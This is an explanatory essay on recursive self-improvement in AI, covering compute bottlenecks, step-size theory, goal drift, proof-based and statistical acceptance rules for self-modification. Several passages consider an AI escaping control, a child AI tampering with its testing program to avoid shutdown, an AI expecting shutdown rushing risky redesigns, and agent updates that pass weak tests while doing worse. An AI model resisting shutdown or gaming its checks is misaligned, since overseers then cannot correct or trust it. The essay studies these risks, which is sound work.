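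This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked a human idea that had worked, and nobody knows how many other human ideas had failed before it. A typical research team might also fall short if it had to match a particular successful paper on a fixed budget. The test covers only one method, but it does show that a model can run many experiments and still make little progress without a good idea to test.

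*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project, CRUX, that found similar weaknesses. The project gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents worked for six days and used thousands of dollars of computing. They did the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

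Such scores depend partly on the scaffold. *Evaluations and Measurement* gives an example from ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The official test set-up deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. A poor result in a research test may therefore come from a fault in the scaffold that a few trials would fix.

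Current models are better at research whose methods are already known. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself and from a fairly vague request. The site also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But if those decisions include the few ideas that matter most, the percentage is a poor measure of how much the company still depends on people.

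### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

The companies' own models provide a different kind of evidence. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it learns to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. Researchers measure the result by its loss. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing.

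Pachocki (2026) published loss figures for OpenAI's models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year in the second.

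AI may have caused part of this change by helping to find better training methods, but the curve doesn't show how many trials were behind it or who proposed them. The LessWrong commenter gw offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), pointing out that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. The company's president had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. Human researchers could therefore have built up improvements that the company applied in a few months, together with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change this explanation accounts for, but it fits the timing well.

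Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it excludes what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two such indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

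METR found more direct evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, where it had access to internal information. According to its report, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it might soon reach this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it had already passed it.

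### The limit set by computing power

A company with a hundred times as many researchers would not progress a hundred times as fast if they all had to share the same computers. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay from the time of GPT-4, used this point to argue against runaway self-improvement. It roughly estimated that automating half of the tasks in AI research is like doubling the number of researchers, automating 90% is like having ten times as many, and full automation might be like having a hundred times as many. Most of these researchers would then be waiting for computers to test their ideas. The money saved on human staff wouldn't help much. The essay cites an estimate that staff account for 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so if AI did their work for free, the company could buy only about a fifth more of everything else.

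Economists study this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Let L be the amount of research labour, whether human or automated, and C the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. A common formula for the speed of progress is

P = (½ L^r + ½ C^r)^(1/r),

where r describes how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, extra labour fully replaces missing computing. The further r falls below zero, the more the scarcer input determines the result.

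Suppose that AI raises research labour tenfold while computing stays the same. If r is −1, then

P = 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Ten times as much labour makes progress less than twice as fast, and even unlimited labour could not more than double its speed. If r is close to 0, the formula becomes approximately the square root of L × C, and ten times as much labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast. If r is 0.5, it makes progress 4.3 times as fast. In these two cases there is no upper limit, so progress could keep accelerating as long as labour kept growing quickly enough.

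This calculation assumes that the extra researchers are no better than the existing ones. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, which has about the same effect as adding computers. If they learn twice as much from each one, C is effectively 2, and with r at −1 and ten times the labour, progress is 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.8. If they learn five times as much, it is 6.7 times as fast. So when computing is the bottleneck, a moderate improvement in judgement can speed up progress more than any number of additional researchers.

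*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* itself allowed that superhuman researchers could get more out of each experiment, or predict from tests on small models how a large one would behave. In 2025 Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought similarly argued that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them on a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. The hyperagent results support this a little, since experienced meta agents found in 50 rounds what untrained ones could not.

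If a better method trains an equally good model with half the computation, the same machines can run twice as many experiments of that kind. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

But small experiments can mislead, because some methods work in a small model and fail in a large one. The Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models, for example, failed when Anthropic tried it on its own systems. Important changes eventually have to be tested at full size, and companies keep increasing that size. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. A company that has to finish one such run before it can plan the next can do only three or four a year, however many researchers it has.

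Attempts to measure r have been inconclusive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour could replace computing fairly easily in their first model, but hardly at all in their second, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the leading AI models. The result depended on the assumption about whether small experiments are good enough, which is the point in dispute.

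More recent evidence from inside AI companies favours the optimists about speed, though it doesn't decide the question. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, and no strongly diminishing returns. But AI companies have been adding computers throughout, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if only labour grew. Increasing one kind of work also seems to increase overall output by less. Anthropic's staff merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but Thomas Kwa, whose estimate appears in *Notes*, calculated that this probably makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive, which may be well short of eightfold.

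The essay also argues, as Kruel did, that discoveries become harder over time, which would slow progress even with unlimited computing. For example, chip companies have had to spend more and more on research to keep up the same rate of improvement. But the essay's description of AI is out of date. It described AI as useful only for routine programming and preparing some training data, and said that AI working on training algorithms would be a sign that much faster progress might be near. AI systems now do some of that work, although InnovationEval's results suggest that they are still poor at inventing the algorithms.

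### Trials that the outside world slows

A robot can't practise picking up a cup as quickly as a program can run a test. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that each physical trial takes time on the robot, needs supervision and a person or machine to put everything back in place, and wears the parts. It may also be unclear whether the trial succeeded. A sensor that checks the robot's grip can register a light touch as a firm hold, and the robot will then learn the wrong movement.

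Improving an AI system can take many trials. Early researchers in robot grasping used tens of thousands of real attempts. If each attempt takes a minute, including the time to put the object back, a single arm needs about four weeks without a break to make 40,000 attempts. Ten arms could finish in under three days. But the grippers wear out and the cameras drift out of alignment as the robots practise, so conditions in the later trials differ slightly from those in the earlier ones.

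More practice does not always help. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which robots collected additional data by themselves. The gains were often modest and soon levelled off, and in some cases performance got worse. A robot may just be repeating the grasps it already does well. It would learn more from a few attempts at the ones it gets wrong, so good judgement about what to try can partly substitute for more trials.

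Simulation can remove much of the delay. The hyperagents' four-legged robot existed only in a physics program, so it could fall over thousands of times without damage. Luo and colleagues also describe robots that practise inside a learned model of their surroundings and use real trials to correct the model. For grasping, such a model must capture how surfaces touch and slip. In the physical studies they reviewed, robots get better at tasks, and some get better at learning. None of these studies has yet isolated a gain from recursion, where an improved method of improvement helps to produce the next one.

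In medicine, researchers have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment, and extra machines cannot remove that delay. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its 80 attempts two at a time, in 40 successive rounds of about eight hours each. If each round were a clinical trial that followed patients for two years, the same search would take 80 years. Running a thousand trials side by side would test more drugs in each round, but researchers would still have to wait two years for the results before using them to choose the next drugs.

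An AI system could shorten the process by choosing better drugs at the start, so that it needed three rounds instead of 40. It could also rely on signs that appear sooner than the outcome that matters, such as a change in a blood test. Doctors already rely on such signs, and this sometimes does serious harm. In the 1980s they gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. Researchers then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in a large trial. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who took the placebo.

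## Small changes or large redesigns

Slow or expensive trials create an incentive to change more in each one. A larger change can bring a larger gain, but it is more likely to fail and can do more damage if it does. Biologists and engineers worked out how the size of a change affects its chance of success long before anyone built a self-improving program.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher asked how large a random mutation can be and still have a fair chance of helping an organism. His model describes the organism by n traits, such as its size or the thickness of its fur, and gives each trait one best value. The organism is then a point in a space of n dimensions, and the best possible organism is another point, at distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the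 best point. As Hwang, Park and Krug explain in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016), when n is large the chance of this is

P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random quantity with a standard bell-shaped distribution is below x.

The formula comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Let u be the part of the movement that goes directly toward the best point. The square of the new distance is z² − 2zu + r², which is smaller than z² only if u exceeds r²/2z. A random movement affects all n traits, so usually very little of it goes in any one direction, and u varies around zero with a typical size of r/√n. Dividing r²/2z by r/√n gives the term in brackets, which is how large u must be, relative to its typical size, for the mutation to be an improvement.

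For a tiny change, the term is close to 0 and the chance of success is close to 50%, because about half of all directions lead towards the target. The chance falls to 16% when the term reaches 1, and to 2% when it reaches 2.

Suppose an organism is at distance 10 from its best point and a mutation has size 2. The mutation has a 31% chance of helping if the organism has 25 traits, 16% if it has 100, and 2% if it has 400. The chance is also 2% if the organism has 100 traits but is at distance 5. The same change is therefore less likely to help as the organism gets more complicated or closer to its best point.

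Fisher concluded that complex organisms must adapt through small mutations, but later biologists pointed out that small mutations often disappear by chance even when they help, so medium-sized ones contribute most. Self-improving programs have a similar problem, because a noisy test often misses a tiny improvement.

The case for small steps also assumes that the target stays still. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms take larger steps than simpler ones when the optimum moves, and smaller steps when it is fixed. Helpful mutations take longer to appear in complex organisms, so the optimum can move further away in the meantime, and large changes are more likely to help when the optimum is far away.

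### The one-fifth rule

The fastest search must use changes of intermediate size, because tiny changes often succeed but gain almost nothing, while huge ones hardly ever succeed. Students at the Technical University of Berlin came to this problem through wind tunnel experiments. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes a test in June 1964 in which the students adjusted a jointed plate in turbulent air. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new shape if it was no worse than the old one. Otherwise they would "return to the old status". This worked better than two standard methods from numerical mathematics. The same approach later produced a hot-water nozzle whose shape was so strange that it took a while for anyone to understand why it performed so well.

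One of the students, Ingo Rechenberg, calculated how large the random changes should be. The calculation uses the same geometry as Fisher's. If x stands for r√n/2z, the average progress per trial, as a fraction of the remaining distance, is

(2x/n) × [φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))],

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Agapie (2022), in *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule*, gives an equivalent formula. It leads to these values:

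| x | Chance that a change helps | Average progress per trial, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 35% |
| 0.61 | 27% | 100% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 93% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 17% |

Progress is fastest when about 27% of the changes succeed. Rechenberg also studied a very different problem, a search along a narrow corridor in which any change that hits a wall fails. Half of all changes point forwards, and the chance of missing every wall falls exponentially with the size s of the change. Average progress is therefore proportional to s × ½e^(−ks), where k depends on the corridor. It is greatest when s = 1/k, which gives a success rate of 1/(2e), or about 18%. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains that a success rate of one fifth is a compromise between these two rates.

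In practice the program counts its successes over a series of trials. If more than a fifth succeed, it makes its changes larger, and if fewer do, it makes them smaller. Even with changes of the best size, random search is slow. With 100 traits, each trial covers on average 0.2% of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 340 trials. With 1,000 traits it takes ten times as many.

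The one-fifth rule makes changes smaller when they fail often, on the assumption that they are too large, but this assumption is sometimes wrong. In a 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that a search could get stuck at a design whose nearest neighbours were all worse, so that only a larger change could improve it. The rule would make the changes smaller there and keep the search stuck. When small improvements have led to such a design, a large redesign may be the only way to improve it further.

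### When failures cost more than time

The one-fifth rule allows four failures for every success. This is reasonable in a wind tunnel, where the experimenter can restore the old shape after a failure and loses only the time the trial took.

Suppose instead that one failure in 100 ends the project. At the size of change given by the one-fifth rule, 100 trials include about 80 failures, and the project has a 45% chance of surviving them all. Much smaller changes, with x at 0.1, need about 268 trials to make the same progress. Nearly half of these trials succeed, but about 145 fail, which lowers the chance of survival to 23%. Small changes are safer only if each failure is also less likely to end the project. If it is an eighth as likely to do so, the chance of survival rises to 83%.

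In *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, Allmendinger and Knowles imagined engineers who send new control software by radio to a few prototypes of a robotic capsule, which patients will eventually swallow. Bad software can destroy a prototype, and the engineers cannot replace it. In the simulations, a search began with 30 devices and lost one whenever it tried a design below a certain quality. On the hardest problems, a conventional search lost all 30 after about 25 of the planned 200 rounds.

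The searches did best when they limited randomness, for example by building on the best designs and changing a small, fixed number of features. But Allmendinger and Knowles did not recommend avoiding all losses. Any untried design might be lethal, so a search limited to designs known to be safe could never try anything new.

### Turchin's two styles of self-improvement

Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation applied a similar distinction to AI in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018). Small changes, which he calls "evolution", include learning, getting more computing power, upgrading a module and writing a new subroutine. They mostly affect the outer parts of the system. Turchin considers them predictable and safe for the AI, but they may not be safe for people.

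Large redesigns, which Turchin calls "revolutions", replace the system's architecture, its goals or its main method of thinking. He expects them to bring most of the gain in capability and to make new small changes possible afterwards. But the system may stop working after a redesign, or end up with different goals.

Goal drift is an unintended change in what a system pursues, caused by a change meant to improve it. A new architecture may need to store the system's goals in a new form, and the translation may introduce errors. Turchin points out that the AI would then have no reason to correct the mistake, since it would judge the result by its new goals. People could still notice the error and intervene if they had a way to compare the old goals with the new ones and the power to switch the system off.

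### A program that edits itself while running

Turchin also describes two mechanical problems that affect even an AI with a good new design. The first is that a program may crash if it edits the code it is running. A computer runs a program step by step and keeps track of its place, so if the program rewrites the lines at that place, the next step may make no sense or no longer exist. An AI that has halted this way cannot repair itself. Turchin concludes that an AI will probably have to edit a copy of its code and restart, with some way of returning to the original if the copy fails.

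An experiment suggests that live editing is less dangerous than this. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that reads and changes its own code in the computer's working memory, including the code that decides what to change. A new version takes over only after the current round has finished, so the agent doesn't edit the step it is carrying out. If an action causes an error, the agent skips the rest of that round's actions and carries the error message into the next round.

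The agent stopped unexpectedly in four of 100 runs on one task, typically after changing its own improvement module. Its performance dropped temporarily in 92 runs, and in 14 it ended up worse than it started. Stopping was much rarer than a bad change that left the agent running, and it did no harm because the researchers could restart the program. An AI that had escaped human control would need another program to restart it, such as a simple monitor that launches the last working version.

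### Parent and child

Editing a copy leads to Turchin's second problem. The copy, which Turchin calls the child, is another AI, and the original, the parent, has to test whether it performs better, whether it has faults and whether it still has the same goals. The parent must be able to switch off a failed child before it can resist, and must accept being replaced by one that passes. Either might refuse, and the child could be right to resist if it is the better system. Like the human developers who built it, the parent must also make sure that a new and possibly more capable system does what its creator wants.

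A parent AI can recognise a much more capable child after a few tests, whereas it may need thousands to detect a slight improvement. But the more capable child is harder to control.

Today's programs mostly avoid this conflict by giving the decision to something outside both versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a separate program decided which children to keep. This would stop working if a child recognised that it was being tested and interfered with the testing program to keep itself running. Turchin suggests that a parent could run its child inside several nested simulations, so that the child is never sure whether it has reached the real world, though he admits that this would take a lot of computing.

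### Which kind of change an AI would choose

In the summary of his March 2018 draft, Turchin predicted that AI will prefer small changes. In a later version, he added that an AI under threat or short of time may choose large redesigns. A secure AI has little to gain from hurrying and could lose its goals in a redesign. A young AI that expects its makers to shut it down, or a rival to overtake it, may need a large gain quickly and accept the risk. Turchin expects many such AIs to destroy themselves in a series of redesigns. An AI that could reach its goal without improving itself might avoid both kinds of change.

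One difficulty with this argument, which Turchin partly acknowledges, is that the AI with the strongest motive for a redesign may be the least able to carry one out. A redesign takes time to prepare and test, so he writes that an AI with very little time may have to postpone it. An AI confined to one computer would also lack the hardware and freedom to build and test a new architecture. Such an AI might try a redesign anyway without proper tests, or it might settle for a few quick improvements. Turchin thinks that a combination of easy improvements could make even a confined AI 10 to 1,000 times as capable, though he offers such figures only as guesses.

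The prediction also assumes that the AI cares about preserving its goals and understands that a redesign could alter them. Current self-improving programs offer little evidence about this, because their developers usually decide what kinds of change to allow. *SMCEvolve* (2026), for example, describes a system that instructs a language model at each step either to make small, precise edits or to rewrite the whole program. A small edit from such a system follows from the instruction, so it is little evidence of what the model would have preferred.

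### Whether small changes add up

If each change improves a system by 1% and the gains multiply, 70 changes double its performance and 700 increase it about a thousandfold. Turchin used similar reasoning when he counted about 30 separate ways an AI could improve and assumed that each would level off after doubling its performance. Together, 30 doublings multiply performance by about a billion. He concluded that an AI could become far more capable than any human even if no improvement helped it make the next one. But his 30 ways include large redesigns, such as a new architecture or a new main method of thinking, so the estimate does not show that small changes alone would be enough.

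The history of language models gives only limited support to small changes. By one estimate, better methods made their training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with individual improvements removed. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements gave only 7.9, apparently because the effects of some of them overlapped. If Turchin's 30 doublings overlapped to the same degree, they would give a factor of about a million instead of a billion.

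Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain in training efficiency of about 3,360 times for the largest models of 2023. Two changes made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts equally. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. This made training about 352 times as efficient. The other was a better way of dividing computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text, which contributed a factor of 3.7.

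This supports, with some reservations, Turchin's view that large redesigns bring most of the progress. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The Transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of computing, from about 8 times in an easy comparison to 29 times in a harder one, so a developer who tested it only on a small scale would have greatly underestimated that advantage. The second change was hardly a redesign, since it kept the architecture and changed the proportions of the training recipe, but it had a greater effect on a large model than most new components did.

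Language models also tend to repeat themselves, which may keep their small changes from producing anything new. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a short program 300 times in a row and kept every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure the model had already produced. Most of the variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", inside the same few templates. An older method that replaced parts of the program at random did not keep returning to the same structures in this way.

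A real search also selects the better programs, and many searches reject programs that resemble earlier ones, so they may avoid some of this repetition. But a thousand small edits by one model may still be much less varied than one would expect from so many.

### Changes with an aim

Models' tendency to repeat themselves also shows that their changes are not random, which weakens the case for small steps. Fisher's formula applies to changes in random directions, whereas a coding agent reads the program and the record of its failures before it proposes a change. Let c be the fraction of a change's total size that points at the target. Then c is 1 for a perfectly aimed change and typically around 1/√n for a random one. The change helps if c is greater than r/(2z).

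At distance 10 with 100 traits, a random change of size 5 has a 0.6% chance of helping. A designer whose aim is only half right (c = 0.5) can reduce the distance from 10 to 8.7 with a change of the same size. It would take about 70 trials of random changes of the best size to get as far. Good judgement therefore makes larger changes worthwhile, and the number of traits then matters much less.

However, this applies only to the traits the designer is trying to improve. Suppose a redesign is meant to improve a system's programming ability, and its goals are already right. The goals are then already at the best point, so in Fisher's model any accidental change makes them worse. A more skilful designer could make larger changes to the system's abilities, but these would also move its goals further unless the design took the goals into account. This is a better argument for Turchin's worry about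 redesigns than the general rule that large changes usually fail.

Small changes can also cause goal drift. If 100 changes each move a system's goals by 0.1 in unrelated directions, the total movement is typically about 1. If they all move the goals in the same direction, perhaps because each removes checks to make the system faster, the total is 10. A series of small changes is safer than one redesign only if somebody occasionally compares the latest version with the original.

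### Small edits with large effects

An edit of a few lines can also be dangerous by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check a user's permission before acting. In one example, the original program checks permission before every protected action. An edited version saves time by storing the result and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token (a digital pass) changes. The edited version passed all of the initial tests.

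The researchers then changed the rules so that a user's permission could depend on someone else's. If that person lost permission, so did the user, but the token's version number stayed the same. The edited program kept acting after the user had lost permission, while the original still behaved correctly because it checked permission every time. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe under the new rules. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

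The models had edited these programs without redesigning them. Their edits relied on an assumption that was true at the time, and the number of changed lines did not indicate what would happen when it stopped being true. The faults were at least easy to repair, since the models soon corrected the unsafe programs when they saw the new rules and continued editing the current versions.

Developers can also limit which code a large change can alter. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that changes programs through small edits, complete rewrites and combinations of two programs. Even in a complete rewrite, the language model may not change certain blocks of code, and the system checks that it hasn't. Developers could put a permission check in such a block, but a rewrite could still change the code outside the block so that it no longer uses the check.

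## Deciding which changes to keep

The edited permission checks passed all of their initial tests, so any rule that relied on those tests alone would have kept them. The safety of a self-improving system therefore depends partly on how much evidence its acceptance rule requires. This can be a mathematical proof that a change helps, or just a higher test score. The rule can also use statistics to limit mistakes over a whole series of changes.

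### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes what a program would need to rely on proof when deciding whether to rewrite itself. One part of the hypothetical program works on its task, and another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, the environment and the rewards the program is meant to collect. The search generates pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof until a proof shows that making the rewrite now will bring a higher expected total of future rewards than leaving the program as it is. The program then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its parts, including the proof searcher.

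If the program is left as it is, the search continues, so the comparison takes into account any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose one rewrite would make the program 10% faster but block another that would double its speed. If the search would soon find the better one, no correct proof could show that the smaller gain is worth taking. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the available computing resources.

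The machine has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove will help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time before finding many of the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks that without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people often adopt improvements without proof. They try a change on a number of cases and keep it if it seems to work, though they are sometimes wrong.

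### Rice's and Löb's theorems

Two results in logic seem to make proof hopeless. In one, published in 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that unless a question about what programs do has the same answer for all of them, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

For example, suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes its backups. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the backups. The new program deletes them only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

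A self-improving system can get around Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to judge every program. Its checker can return "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the system can reject any change the checker cannot decide. It will lose some good changes, but every change it accepts will still come with a proof. Programmers can also write code so that it is easier to prove correct. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

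Löb's theorem (1955) applies to a logic that can express statements about its own proofs. In the form given in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if such a logic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. The logic therefore cannot show that a proof of X would be reliable unless it can already prove X.

Suppose an AI is building a successor that acts only after proving that its action is safe. The AI cannot foresee all the successor's actions, so it tries to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, Löb's theorem allows this only for actions that the AI can already prove safe, so the AI would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains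 their result that each AI in such a series can prove the consistency only of a successor with a weaker logic, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

The obstacle arises only when an AI needs to trust everything its successor might prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that approving one particular action is easier. It suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. An AI could also prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, since this claim is about one routine and not all future proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle itself.

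The axioms are a bigger practical problem. A proof about the outside world has to start from axioms about how likely various events are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that these axioms are arbitrary and that a proof based on them is therefore no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

### A higher test score

Most self-improving programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test scores instead of proofs. The simplest rule of this kind is greedy, which means that it replaces the incumbent whenever the candidate scores higher. Its mistakes add up over a long series. If each change has a probability p of being ruinous, the chance of escaping ruin over N changes is

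(1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 changes is 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 changes, the risk of each has to be about 0.01%. For the same chance of surviving a billion changes, it would have to be about one in 100 billion. No feasible number of tests could establish such a low risk, which is a good reason to want proofs even though they are difficult.

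The formula assumes that every change brings a new 1% risk. The risk might instead come from a single flaw in the test, with a 1% chance that the flaw exists. The chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake would then stay at 99% or more, no matter how many changes followed.

Most bad changes are not ruinous, and Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often a greedy rule accepts these less harmful ones. Agents edited their own instructions, memory and working methods for 30 rounds. In each round, the rule compared one candidate with the current version on up to 40 examples from a pool of 200. The researchers tested two language models on three sets of tasks, with five runs for each combination, and also scored every version on 300 test examples that the rule never used. On average, 45.59% of the accepted updates did no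 better on these 300 examples than the version they replaced.

One of these updates changed a single instruction for an agent that solved programming problems. The agent had been told to stop as soon as it had a program in a readable form, and the new instruction told it to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. With the new instruction, the agent did better on four of the 40 problems, worse on two and the same on the other 34. This raised its average from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the rule accepted the change. But if each of the six changed results had been equally likely to be better or worse, at least four would have been better 34% of the time. On the 300 test problems, the change lowered the average from 75.07% to 67.00%.

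The new instruction may have encouraged the agent to look only at the first example. One test problem asked how many days off a year on Mars can have, given its length in days and a seven-day week with two days off. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks. The candidate's program got this right but didn't count days off that could fall in an incomplete week, so it passed only one of the five tests. The old version had passed all five.

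Greedy rules also go wrong when they reuse the same questions. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used 20 fixed questions both to suggest changes and to judge them. After ten rounds, the score on these questions rose by 24.44 points, while the score on separate test questions fell by 2.15. One agent stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga album. This fixed its mistake on that question, but the agent also retrieved the stored answer for other questions containing the word "album" and then left out passages it needed. The change made 13 test answers worse and none better.

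### An error budget

A statistical test can guard against luck by requiring stronger evidence that a change helps. Its significance level, α, is the highest chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. At the usual level of 5%, five out of 100 useless changes would still pass on average. An error budget limits the probability of making even one such mistake across the whole series of tests.

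Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and divide a budget δ among all the tests that a system will ever run. One way to do this is to give test number k the allowance

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The series adds up to exactly δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all the terms after the first cancel. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

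Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ, however long the series and however the system chooses its proposals. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the chances of each. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system never gets worse by the chosen measure. This holds only if the developers fix the candidate, the scoring and the allowance before they collect the new test results, count failed tests, and do not reset the count after a restart. The theorem does not guarantee progress, since a rule that rejects every change also satisfies it.

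A developer may also check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good. This gives a useless change many chances to pass, and an ordinary test does not correct for that. An anytime-valid certificate does. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the candidate in each comparison, at odds that would be fair if the two versions were equally good. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every comparison and accept the candidate at the 5% level as soon as the gambler reaches $20.

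If the gambler always bets a fifth of the money, a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so 17 wins in a row are enough to accept a candidate. But if a candidate wins 55% of the time, bets this large lose slightly more in the long run than they gain, so the test may never accept this improvement, even with unlimited data.

### How many tests a small gain needs

Wu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of tests. It uses paired tests, in which the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same task. If the true average gain is μ and the developers accept a probability β of missing it, they have enough pairs when

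n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, the square roots are about 1.73 and 1.27, and the square of their sum is 9.0. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points (μ = 0.05) then requires 18/0.0025, or about 7,200 pairs. Detecting a gain of 1 point requires 25 times as many, about 180,000.

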